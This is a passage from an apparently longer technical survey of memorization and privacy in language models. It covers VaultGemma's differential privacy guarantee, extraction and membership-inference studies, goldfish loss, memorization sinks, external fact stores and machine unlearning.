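Google trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, according to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025). That comes to 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation could have trained a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters. Comparing VaultGemma with other models of its size therefore understates how much performance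 is lost by training privately.

### What the guarantee covers

VaultGemma's guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so one unit may hold part of a book or several unrelated web pages.

If the choir treasurer's phone number has ten random digits and occurs in one sequence, the guarantee keeps the probability that the model completes it correctly below one in a billion. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, the announcement of the model, that it "essentially does not know" a fact found in only one sequence but can generally supply information found in many.

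The limit weakens quickly with repetition, and Google's own sampling repeated some documents. From most sources it drew a document fewer than three times, but in the worst case it drew one up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. Group privacy gives these limits for the phone number:

| Sequences that contain the number | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
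| 3 | 1 in 17 million |
| 7 | 1 in 4,100 |
| 11 | 95% |
| 12 or more | no limit |

The real probabilities are probably far lower. But once a text occurs in a dozen sequences, this calculation guarantees no protection, however long or unusual the text is.

The delta is also high for a dataset of this size. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so delta is slightly above 1/n. At that level, the definition alone does not rule out publishing one random record in full. DP-SGD does not do this, because its noise obscures every record at every step. The same training run should also satisfy the definition with a smaller delta and a larger epsilon.

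### Benchmark scores and factual recall

*VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2 1.5B, which OpenAI released in 2019. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia, no answer options) | about 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
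| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. GPT-2's score on ARC-Challenge is inconsistent with its other results and may not be comparable.

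On TriviaQA, the test that depends most directly on recalling facts, VaultGemma's score is only 28% of Gemma 3's. On four other tests, it keeps between 58% and 80% of Gemma 3's margin over guessing. This pattern looks like the loss on rare facts that the long-tail theorem predicts, but VaultGemma also keeps just 39% of the margin on HellaSwag, which requires little knowledge of rare facts, and 11% on ARC-Challenge.

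Trivia is also a poor test of the theorem, because most facts that quiz questions ask about occur in many documents. Suppose a model that had never seen a fact would guess the answer one time in a million. At epsilon 2, the ceiling on accuracy disappears once seven sequences contain the fact. In 13 trillion tokens, most trivia facts probably appear in well over seven sequences, so the ceiling can explain only a small part of the 28-point gap.

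In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested recall in longer texts by having models write Wikipedia articles from their titles. They used an automated checker to measure what share of the models' claims the real articles supported.

| Topics | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 39.5% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
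| AI products and related subjects | 43.2% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| Random articles | 22.0% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

Gemma 2 2B trained on the same mixture of text as VaultGemma, but it has twice as many parameters, which probably accounts for some of its lead. VaultGemma and GPT-2 did about equally well on the Wikipedia science articles, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles and GPT-2's training data ended before they were written.

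### A memorization test that found nothing

Google ran the standard test of discoverable extraction on about a million samples of VaultGemma's training text, spread evenly across the sources. It detected no exact matches and no matches within an edit distance of 10%. Every non-private Gemma model showed some memorization on this test.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the test mostly samples text that occurs only once, which models almost never reproduce even when trained without differential privacy. The Hubble experiments described earlier support this objection, since a single copy of a passage was barely detectable in them. The test still has some value, because the non-private models did reproduce some of their samples. But it leaves out repeated text, for which a per-sequence guarantee is weakest.

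Diwan and his co-authors therefore tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. The models may have predicted some of these passages without having memorized them, and the researchers didn't test unseen text to check. But prediction can't explain every case, because VaultGemma completed the second half of a hash, a string of arbitrary characters that can't be inferred from the context.

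Diwan and colleagues also looked for personal information with 200 short prompts, such as the start of a sentence giving someone's email address. In two cases (1%), they could match the output to a real person. One output gave a council employee's name, employer and existing email address, along with a phone number for which they confirmed only the country code. The rate is very uncertain because the prompts combined six templates with ten first names, so at most 60 were different, and the model always chose its most probable token, so repeated prompts gave the same output. They say that this is not calibrated evidence of memorization, because they could not check the training data.

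Both findings are consistent with the guarantee, which covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens. Text that occurs five times in the Pile may occur in hundreds of VaultGemma's sequences, and a council's website may list an employee's contact details on many pages. To demonstrate a violation, researchers would have to show that one particular sequence raised the probability of some outcome by more than a factor of 7.4, plus delta. The findings do show that protecting each sequence can leave a person's details unprotected. If ten other websites copy the choir's page, the treasurer has almost no formal protection left.

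### Private fine-tuning

Most developers who use differential privacy apply it only during fine-tuning. They take an ordinary pretrained model and use DP-SGD to train it further on a smaller dataset, such as a hospital's records.

Two papers from October 2021 made this approach popular, *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* and *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*. The second used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained parameters and trains a small number of added ones. At epsilon 6.7, private training with LoRA reached an average accuracy of 88.2% on four language tasks. With epsilon below 2, it was only 2.1 points less accurate than non-private training at judging film reviews, and 3.8 points less accurate at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks have two or three possible labels, and the model has already learned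 most of what it needs to choose between them during pretraining, so accuracy depends little on what it learns from any single record.

Differential privacy reduces performance more when models generate text. *JUMP* (2026) reports on a model fine-tuned on scientific papers with and without differential privacy, with everything else kept the same. The table gives the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between (lower is better), and the AUC of the stronger of two membership inference attacks.

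| Epsilon | Perplexity | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 4.66 | 0.675 |
| 20 | 7.05 | 0.520 |
| 10 | 7.89 | 0.514 |
| 1 | 18.67 | 0.502 |

Even at an epsilon of 20, which guarantees almost no privacy, the noise made this attack nearly useless and the model noticeably worse. Wu (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, proposes fine-tuning only selected parts of a model, but still describes the gap between private and non-private fine-tuning as substantial.

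New facts are especially hard to learn privately. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI products and related subjects, chosen so that the model could not have known about most of them. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the claims it wrote on these subjects were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at epsilon 16 and 31.6% at epsilon 8. The differences are small, and the one between ordinary training and epsilon 16 was not statistically significant. On the science articles, the private models often had lower perplexity than the non-private one but made more false claims, so a developer who tracks only perplexity could miss the problem.

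### Protecting people instead of records

A guarantee for each record may offer little to a person with many records, as the earlier example of Reddit posts showed. User-level privacy protects all of a person's records together. To provide it, the developer combines the updates from those records and clips the total.

Training language models with differential privacy predates today's large models. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) trained next-word predictors with user-level privacy and lost almost no accuracy, provided the dataset had enough users. The main drawback was the extra computation. Later work, including *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), applies user-level privacy to the fine-tuning of pretrained models. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level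 Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with hundreds of millions of parameters this way, using data from hundreds of thousands of people.

The number of users is the main constraint. A hospital with 26,000 reports on 5,000 patients has only 5,000 units, so it needs more noise for the same epsilon. With web text, it is often impossible to tell which pages concern the same person. Sinha and McKenna give this as the reason for VaultGemma's choice of unit, and say user-level privacy would be better wherever data map clearly to users.

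### Whether public data is public

Private fine-tuning works as well as it does because the pretrained model has already learned so much without privacy protection. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini criticized this arrangement in *Position* (2022). People post things on the web that they did not mean to share widely, and others post things about them. Fine-tuning with DP-SGD doesn't remove such material from a model that has already memorized it, so calling the result "private" can mislead the public. The three also doubted that the usual benchmarks show much about how private fine-tuning performs on sensitive data, because the tasks resemble what is already on the web.

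The first objection is correct, and *VaultGemma* repeats it as a reason to pretrain privately. One reply is that the guarantee still covers the fine-tuning data, which may be much more sensitive than anything on the web. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model adds no new risk to the pretraining data, since anyone can already attack that model. Sinha and colleagues take this narrower position and define the threat as extraction from a specific fine-tuning dataset. The reply is sound as long as the developer names the dataset that the guarantee covers.

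Pretraining with differential privacy answers the objection more fully, but the resulting model is only as accurate as VaultGemma. This approach also does not solve the problem of repeated text, because a per-sequence guarantee gives little protection to widely copied personal information.

The doubt about benchmarks has gained support since 2022. Private fine-tuning did well at classifying film reviews, a task pretraining had prepared the models for, but it taught GPT-J little about products missing from its pretraining data. A developer whose records contain mostly new information should expect results closer to the GPT-J result.

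### Comparisons with other defences

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, January 2026) compared several defences on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The models learned to write follow-up plans, a task that did not require the names in the records. The defences included UnDial, an unlearning method, and DPO, which trains a model to prefer text with the names masked. The attack gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter, and the paper measured how often the output contained any name from the dataset.

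| Llama model | Task score, 1B | Names produced, 1B | Task score, 8B | Names produced, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.523 | 9,638 | 0.399 | 8,379 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.715 | 11,754 | 0.739 | 7,564 |
| Differential privacy, epsilon 6 | 0.699 | 5,624 | 0.715 | 6,594 |
| UnDial | 0.673 | 9,456 | 0.635 | 11,215 |
| DPO | 0.708 | 6,298 | 0.701 | 43 |

Szep and colleagues conclude that differential privacy protects the small model best but is less effective at preventing memorization in the larger one, where DPO works much better. The first row casts doubt on the conclusion about the larger model. Before fine-tuning, that model had never seen these private records, but it produced 8,379 matching names, presumably because many of them are common. The model trained with differential privacy produced fewer, so this attack gives no evidence that it had memorized any. After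 DPO, the model produced 43, far fewer than guessing yields, which means that it has learned to withhold names, though it may still have memorized some of them. The counts also vary widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 2,800 for ordinary fine-tuning of the small model.

In September 2026, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues published a broader comparison in *TRAP*. Their method splits the records in half and trains a reference model on one half. It then trains the main model on the other half and penalizes it for every token to which it gives a much higher probability than the reference model does. Both models can learn patterns that the two halves share, so the penalty falls mainly on details of individual records.

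In one test, 20 of 2,000 training examples contained a question about a job applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that did not appear in the applicant's file. An undefended model memorized these 20 numbers almost perfectly. TRAP brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model and raised the loss by only a few thousandths. Models trained with differential privacy approached that level only when their loss was several times that of the undefended model. On student essays and clinical cases, they reached that level only after losing most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

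TRAP has no formal guarantee, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it. The favourite numbers are also outliers in the sense of the long-tail theorem. No later case depends on them, so a model performs just as well without them. If a rare reaction to a drug appeared in one patient's record, the reference model would not have learned it, and TRAP would discourage the main model from learning it. The small loss of performance in these tests therefore does not refute the theorem.

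### Tail, noise or model size

Private models may lose accuracy for at least three reasons: they can't memorize rare facts, DP-SGD adds noise that only a great deal of data and computation can overcome, and private models tend to be small. Size alone can't explain the gap on TriviaQA, since Gemma 3 1B, which was trained without privacy, is as small as VaultGemma. Size matters more to a developer with a fixed computing budget, who could have trained a far larger model without privacy.

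Several results suggest that the performance lost under differential privacy comes from the noise added during training. McKenna and colleagues found that at an epsilon of 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters still behaves more like it does at epsilon 1 than without privacy. In the clinical cases, TRAP reduced memorization while keeping most of the benefit of fine-tuning, so much of the accuracy that differential privacy lost on new cases was avoidable.

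To test the effect of repetition, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, that appeared between 1 and 60 times per epoch. Without noise, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per epoch. At epsilon 30 it needed 60 repetitions, and at epsilon 13 or below it learned none of the facts. The theorem doesn't limit how well a model can learn a fact with 60 copies, so the training method must have caused the failure. However, the facts made up only 580 examples per epoch, and private training does badly on small datasets, so these thresholds don't apply to pretraining.

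By a rough calculation, it would take about 48 sequences, all pushing VaultGemma's parameters in exactly the same direction, to match the noise added during training. Each sequence entered about four batches and could add a gradient of at most one clipping length each time. The noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of 0.61 clipping lengths per step, which adds up to about 194 over 100,000 steps. The true number of sequences is probably higher, because the calculation ignores the optimizer and real sequences are mostly about things other than a single fact. By comparison, the privacy guarantee itself stops limiting recall of a ten-digit number at 12 sequences.

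The long tail must cause some loss too, because no model with VaultGemma's guarantee can reliably reproduce an unpredictable fact that appeared in only one training sequence. But the extraction results suggest that ordinary language models seldom reproduce such facts either, so this loss adds little to the measured gap between private and non-private models. Most of that gap so far probably comes from noise and the computation needed to overcome it. The tail would matter more if non-private models became better at reproducing facts that appeared only once in their training data.

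A developer could separate the causes by training private and non-private models of several sizes on the same data and comparing their accuracy on facts grouped by how many sequences contain them. If the gap comes from the tail of rare facts, it should be concentrated among facts in fewer than about ten sequences, and larger batches at the same epsilon should not close it. Noise would also affect facts found in dozens or hundreds of sequences, and larger batches should help with those. If model size is the problem, small non-private models should fail on the same facts. Google has VaultGemma's training data and could count the sequences, but it does not appear to have published such a breakdown.

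## Other training methods that limit what a model stores

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, including those a model would never have memorized. Several less demanding methods target memorization itself by changing the training text, the loss, or where a system stores what it has learned. None of them provides a formal guarantee, so the evidence for each comes from experiments.

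### Deduplication

Most of the text that models reproduce verbatim appeared many times in their training data, so the simplest remedy is to delete the extra copies, which is called deduplication. Lee and colleagues argued for this in 2021 and, according to *Merlin* (2026), found that removing exact repeats reduced verbatim memorization about tenfold. Kandpal and colleagues presented deduplication as a privacy measure in 2022.

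Developers now routinely deduplicate their training data, and many also remove near-duplicates. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), for example, uses MinHash, a fast way to estimate how much two texts overlap, with a Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements (typically short runs of words) that both texts contain, divided by the number that occur in either. Two texts with 1,000 distinct elements each would have to share 889 of them to count as duplicates. Ten differently worded pages that all give the choir treasurer's phone number would therefore pass the filter. *Merlin* cites a finding that inexact copies contribute about 80% as much to memorization as exact ones.

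Deduplication can reduce accuracy on rare kinds of text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained models on web text with a small share of children's stories. A 360-million-parameter model that saw the same stories repeatedly predicted new stories better than one that saw each story once.

Deleting copies also does not protect text that occurs only once. It turns repeated passages into singletons, whose labels an accurate learner has to memorize if the long-tail theorem applies. Deduplication works because current models rarely reproduce singletons, and it would protect less if future models memorized more of them.

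### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed the goldfish loss, which ignores a fraction of the tokens, such as one in four, when it scores the model's predictions:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens included in the loss. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes its output diverge from the original.

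If a model gives every token of a memorized passage a probability of 99.9%, it will reproduce 256 tokens without error 77% of the time. If training skipped a third of those tokens, and the model predicts each skipped token correctly with a probability of 95%, the chance of reproducing all 256 falls to about 1%.

Training must skip the same tokens whenever a passage recurs, because otherwise the copies would together reveal the whole passage. The method therefore feeds the tokens before each token (13 in the recommended setting) into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Training skips the token if this number is below a cutoff.

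In the harshest test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. The goldfish loss requires more computation, because a model that skips one token in four must process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. Benchmark scores showed no systematic decline. But one membership inference attack still identified well over 60% of the training passages with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, since the model had learned from most of their tokens.

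Swiss researchers used the method at a much larger scale in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, leaving 2% of the tokens out of the loss. They also inserted passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times. When given the start of one of these passages, the models produced text no closer to the original than they did for passages outside the training data. By contrast, *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss reproduced most such passages almost perfectly after 128 exposures.

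The goldfish loss may not fully explain the Apertus result. With 2% of tokens skipped, a model that had memorized the rest would reproduce about 50 tokens at a time. The 70-billion-parameter model's longest matching runs averaged about six tokens, compared with five for unseen passages, so it had hardly memorized the other tokens either. Dilution probably helped, since 128 copies in 15 trillion tokens is about four per 500 billion, and four copies in 500 billion tokens were barely detectable in the Hubble experiments.

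Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in this way and placing it early in training, where their models forgot it. The Apertus models, however, seemed to remember passages from the first 9 trillion tokens better than later ones. The two sets of passages may have differed in difficulty, so it is unclear whether early placement helps.

The method failed on 22 of 10,672 test passages. All 22 came from works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which appear across the web in slightly different forms. A different line break changes the hash, so training skips different tokens in each version and the model can learn the whole text.

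Short secrets are a greater weakness. If each digit of the treasurer's phone number is one token, skipping 2% of tokens leaves all ten digits in the loss 82% of the time. Skipping 25% leaves them all in only 6% of the time, but an attacker has just ten possibilities to try for each missing digit. If several pages give the number in different contexts, the loss will probably include every digit at least once.

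### Scrubbing personal details

Scrubbing means removing personal details from the data before training, or replacing them with placeholders. Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed such details from the Apertus data partly because anyone can download the models and undo safeguards added later.

Scrubbing works best for details with a recognizable format, such as phone numbers. The format shows that a phone number is a singleton the model can do without. A learner in Feldman's theorem has no way to tell which singletons it can do without.

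Many identifying details have no such format. A story about a village's only ostrich farmer identifies the farmer even without a name. Wei and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that even small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed the personas of the people chatting. Scrubbing the record of a rare drug reaction enough to hide the patient could also remove the details a model needs to recognize the next case.

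### Memorization sinks

Another approach lets the model memorize, but only in parameters that the developer can later switch off. Ghosal and colleagues found that the obvious way to do this fails. If repeated text updates only a reserved set of neurons, the units that make up a network's layers, the other neurons learn nothing from that text. They also come to depend on the reserved neurons, so switching those off harms the whole model.

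Their alternative has shared neurons, which are active for every text, and a pool of "memorization sinks". Each text has an identifier that always activates the same randomly chosen sinks. In the shared neurons, updates from other texts keep overwriting a text's details, but those updates rarely affect its sinks. The details therefore accumulate in the sinks, which leaves little of them for the shared neurons to learn. The shared neurons retain general patterns because these recur in many texts.

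Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Ordinary training produced a large gap between the loss on repeated stories and on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the models predicted new stories about as well as ordinarily trained models did. The method depends on recognizing copies of a text. In smaller experiments, it still worked when 10% of repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%.

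The same researchers extended the idea in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each article activated 100 of the 8,000 sinks in a layer, so two articles share only one or two sinks on average. Switching off an article's sinks removed facts found only in that article but preserved facts that other articles also contained. The result closely matched a model trained without the article. The model averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model.

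Accuracy falls when the sinks are off because the model can no longer supply facts found only in that article. To measure accuracy with the sinks on, the researchers activated those of the article that contained the answer. Users don't specify that article when they ask a question, so a working system would first have to find it.

### Facts in an external store

Other designs store facts outside the network. SILO, an early example, kept legally risky text out of training and let the model retrieve it from a separate store. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) went further by separating facts from the text around them. Researchers now call this design a limited-memory language model.

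A helper model first marks facts in the training text in the form (entity, relation) → value, such as (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio. About 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text yielded 54.6 million such facts, which went into a database. During training, the main model reads each value, but the loss excludes it, so the model learns to look up the fact instead of recalling it. In use, the model writes a query, receives the value and continues generating text.

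A model of this kind with 382 million parameters wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the claims were correct. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%, and LLaMA2-7B, with 18 times as many parameters, scored 34.0%. With its database turned off, the first model's score fell to 12.8%.

A successor, *Co-LMLM*, appeared in July 2026 (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its first author, Yair Feldman, is not the Feldman of the long-tail theorem. Co-LMLM searches with a list of numbers from the network's internal state instead of a written query, and its entries can be any short piece of text. The table shows percentage scores for models trained on web text.

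| Model | TriviaQA (general trivia) | PopQA (lesser-known subjects) | SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | Correct claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 360 million parameters | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 11.9 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million parameters | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 33.3 |
| The same Co-LMLM with its store off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 16.2 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 45.1 | 24.0 | 2.1 | 17.5 |

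How much smaller a model can be depends on which facts it is asked about. Co-LMLM scores twice as high as a model nearly five times its size on lesser-known subjects, but lower than that model on general trivia. On SimpleQA Verified, it scores about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model from 2025. However, Co-LMLM can look facts up, and the benchmark is meant to measure what models know without doing so.

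### What moving the information achieves

The lower bounds on excess memorization apply to everything a system uses to make predictions. In the game between Alice and Bob, a database that Bob consults is part of Alice's message. An external store is therefore consistent with the bounds, because it only moves information out of the network's parameters. Co-LMLM's Wikipedia store has about 240 million entries. One of its compression settings implies 240 bytes per search key, so the keys alone take up about 58 gigabytes, or 80 times as much as the network's parameters at 16 bits each.

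Moving facts out of the parameters still gives a developer more control. A hospital could let all its doctors use the same network but open a patient's entries only to those treating that patient. Ordinary parameters can't be divided this way because every user runs all of them. The operator can also log which entry the system retrieved for each answer, and Co-LMLM links every entry to its source document.

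A fact can then be deleted by removing its entry from the database. Zhao and colleagues tested this with invented profiles of 200 authors, deleting the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never trained on those facts, and performance on everything else did not fall. A method that changed the parameters of an ordinary model made that model less useful.

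This protection covers only facts that the helper model has marked. If the helper model misses the treasurer's number, the main model trains on the digits as usual. Some knowledge remains in the parameters. With its store off, Co-LMLM still completed 33% of the statements in another factual test, although some of those answers were guessable. The store also creates a new risk, because anyone who steals it can read its entries without an extraction attack.

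### Rare skills and patterns

A fact such as a birthplace suits a database because it is short and answers one question, but a rare skill, such as using an unusual proof technique, has no single value to look up. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to find a suitable format for anything beyond facts about entities. Limited-memory models match ordinary ones on general tests of language understanding, which shows that the network retains common skills but doesn't show that rare skills can be stored outside it.

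A system can, in principle, store whole examples instead of facts. An earlier design, kNN-LM, finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and uses the words that followed them to adjust its predictions. Like the nearest-neighbour classifier in Feldman's theory, such a system could use the record of one rare drug reaction to help with the next patient.

The network must then recognize that the cases match and work out what the old one implies for the new one. Recognition is a weak point even for facts. Most of Co-LMLM's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, and forcing it to query the store before answering raised some scores by up to 9.3 points. A rare skill may be harder to retrieve than a fact, because two problems that need the same proof technique can have few words in common.

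The experiments with sinks suggest that patterns shared by several rare texts stay in the network. The models kept their improvement at predicting new children's stories after the sinks were turned off, so the shared neurons had learned the style, while the sinks absorbed much of the detail of individual stories. No comparable evidence exists for a pattern with only one example. An external store may hold that example without giving the model the skill to use it.

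## Removing training data from a trained model

An ordinary model, unlike an external store of facts, has no entry that a developer could delete, because training spreads each record's effect across parameters that the model also uses for everything else. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that effect after training. Much of the research responds to laws that let people demand the deletion of their personal data.

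### Exact removal, approximate removal and suppression

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, call the records that have to go the forget set and all others the retain set. They compare an unlearning algorithm, which modifies the existing model, with retraining from scratch on the retain set alone. Both procedures are random, so each produces a probability distribution over models. The algorithm is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every set B of possible models,

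Pr[the unlearned model is in B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the retrained model is in B] + δ

and the inequality also holds with the two models swapped. Unlearning is exact if ε and δ are both zero, and approximate otherwise.

Retraining is the standard of comparison because a record left out of training cannot affect the parameters. It also takes a lot of compute, since the developer has to repeat the whole run even to remove a single record. For VaultGemma, that would take about another 3 × 10²³ operations.

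Some exact methods reduce the amount of retraining by training several models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the model that used it. With 20 parts, one request means redoing 5% of the computation, but 50 requests scattered at random mean redoing about 92% of it. The design also reduces accuracy on rare cases, because only one of the 20 models was trained on any given singleton and the other 19 will usually outvote it.

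In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing training data from suppressing outputs. Suppression makes unwanted text less likely to appear but does not guarantee that the text's effect on the parameters is gone. A developer can suppress text by training the model further or by filtering its outputs. Most methods that researchers call unlearning for generative models only suppress outputs. Bogen and colleagues argue that these methods have more in common with alignment, the training that steers a model towards the behaviour its developers want.

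### The accuracy that removal must cost

An example's memorization score is how much accuracy a model loses on that example when trained without it. For the upturned frog described earlier, exact unlearning must therefore lower the share of networks that label it correctly from 98% to 13%. If the share stays near 98%, the photograph still influences the networks. The unlearning has gone too far if the share drops to zero, because such unusually low accuracy is evidence that the photograph was once in the training data.

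Removing influential training examples also lowers a model's accuracy on similar new cases. Feldman and Zhang found this when they retrained networks without about a thousand influential CIFAR-100 images. If an unlearning method removed the same images but accuracy on the similar test images did not fall, the method would not have removed the images' effect.

The total loss of accuracy depends on who asks for deletion. In the Zipf example with 50,000 subpopulations and ten classes, suppose a random tenth of the people withdraw their records. The model must then guess on at least an additional 0.8% of new cases, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to its error. The loss is larger if people with unusual records are more likely to withdraw. Removing one ordinary record from a large subpopulation has almost no effect on accuracy, because the model can learn the same thing from the remaining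 records.

### Why highly memorized examples are harder to remove

Zhao and colleagues tested this connection on image networks. They ranked the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by memorization score and formed three forget sets of 3,000 images from each dataset: those with the lowest scores, those closest to 0.5 and those with the highest. They then compared each unlearned network with a retrained one using a "tug-of-war" score:

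score = (1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test)

Each d is the absolute difference in accuracy between the two networks on the forget set, the retain set or the test set. A score of 1 means that the two networks have the same accuracy on each of the three sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, least memorized | CIFAR-10, middle | CIFAR-10, most memorized | CIFAR-100, least memorized | CIFAR-100, middle | CIFAR-100, most memorized |
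|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 | 0.983 | 0.516 | 0.026 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.768 |
| NegGrad+ (also raises the loss on the forget set) | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 | 0.986 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
| SalUn (trains on wrong labels for the forget set) | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.564 | 0.538 |

The first row mostly follows from the definition of memorization. The original CIFAR-10 network labelled all the images correctly, while retrained networks labelled 99.7% of the least memorized images correctly but only 23.4% of the most memorized ones. The methods in the other rows close only part of the gap between the original and retrained networks. After fine-tuning, the network still labelled 45.8% of the most memorized CIFAR-10 images correctly, almost twice the proportion for retrained networks. NegGrad+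 left the figure at 48.4% and also lowered test accuracy to 76%, compared with 83% for the retrained network.

SalUn, which trains the network on wrong labels, reversed the pattern on CIFAR-10. This aggressive method suits images that a retrained network would get wrong anyway, but on the least memorized images it reduced accuracy to 81.3%, compared with 99.7% after retraining.

Unlearning was also harder when the network's features placed the forget set close to the retain set. In that case, forcing a wrong label onto one image tends to change the labels the network gives to neighbouring images. This resembles the coupling in Feldman's theory, where memorization is useful because memorizing one example helps with similar ones. That link also makes it hard to remove one example without affecting others.

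Zhao and colleagues got better results by treating the groups differently. For a mixed CIFAR-10 forget set, they left the least memorized third alone, used fine-tuning for the middle third and applied SalUn to the most memorized third. This achieved a tug-of-war score of 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best single method applied to the whole set. Exact memorization scores take a lot of computation, but a substitute based on the network's confidence during training gave similar gains and took 8 to 17% of the time needed for retraining. But the tug-of-war score compares only accuracies, and two networks with equal accuracy can still differ in what they reveal about their training data.

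### Removing some records can expose others

A record that is safe to leave in the training data may become exposed when other records are removed. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, trained 200,000 networks on random halves of a dataset and measured how easily a membership inference attack detected each image. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed of the 50,000 images, trained new networks on random halves of the remaining data, and repeated the attack.

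On CIFAR-10, the original attack detected 1.5% of the training images at a false alarm rate of 0.01%. Leaving the 5,000 most exposed images out of the count reduced this to 0.1%, the rate one would expect after deleting them. The actual rate after deletion was 0.6%, because images that had been safe became exposed.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations:

- Measurement noise was negligible, since exposure scores from two separate sets of 100,000 networks had a correlation of 0.9998.
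- The smaller dataset was not the cause, because deleting 5,000 random images barely changed the attack's success.
- Freed capacity did not explain the effect either. Adding 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which a network would have to memorize, did not protect the remaining images.
- The effect persisted after the researchers removed duplicates.

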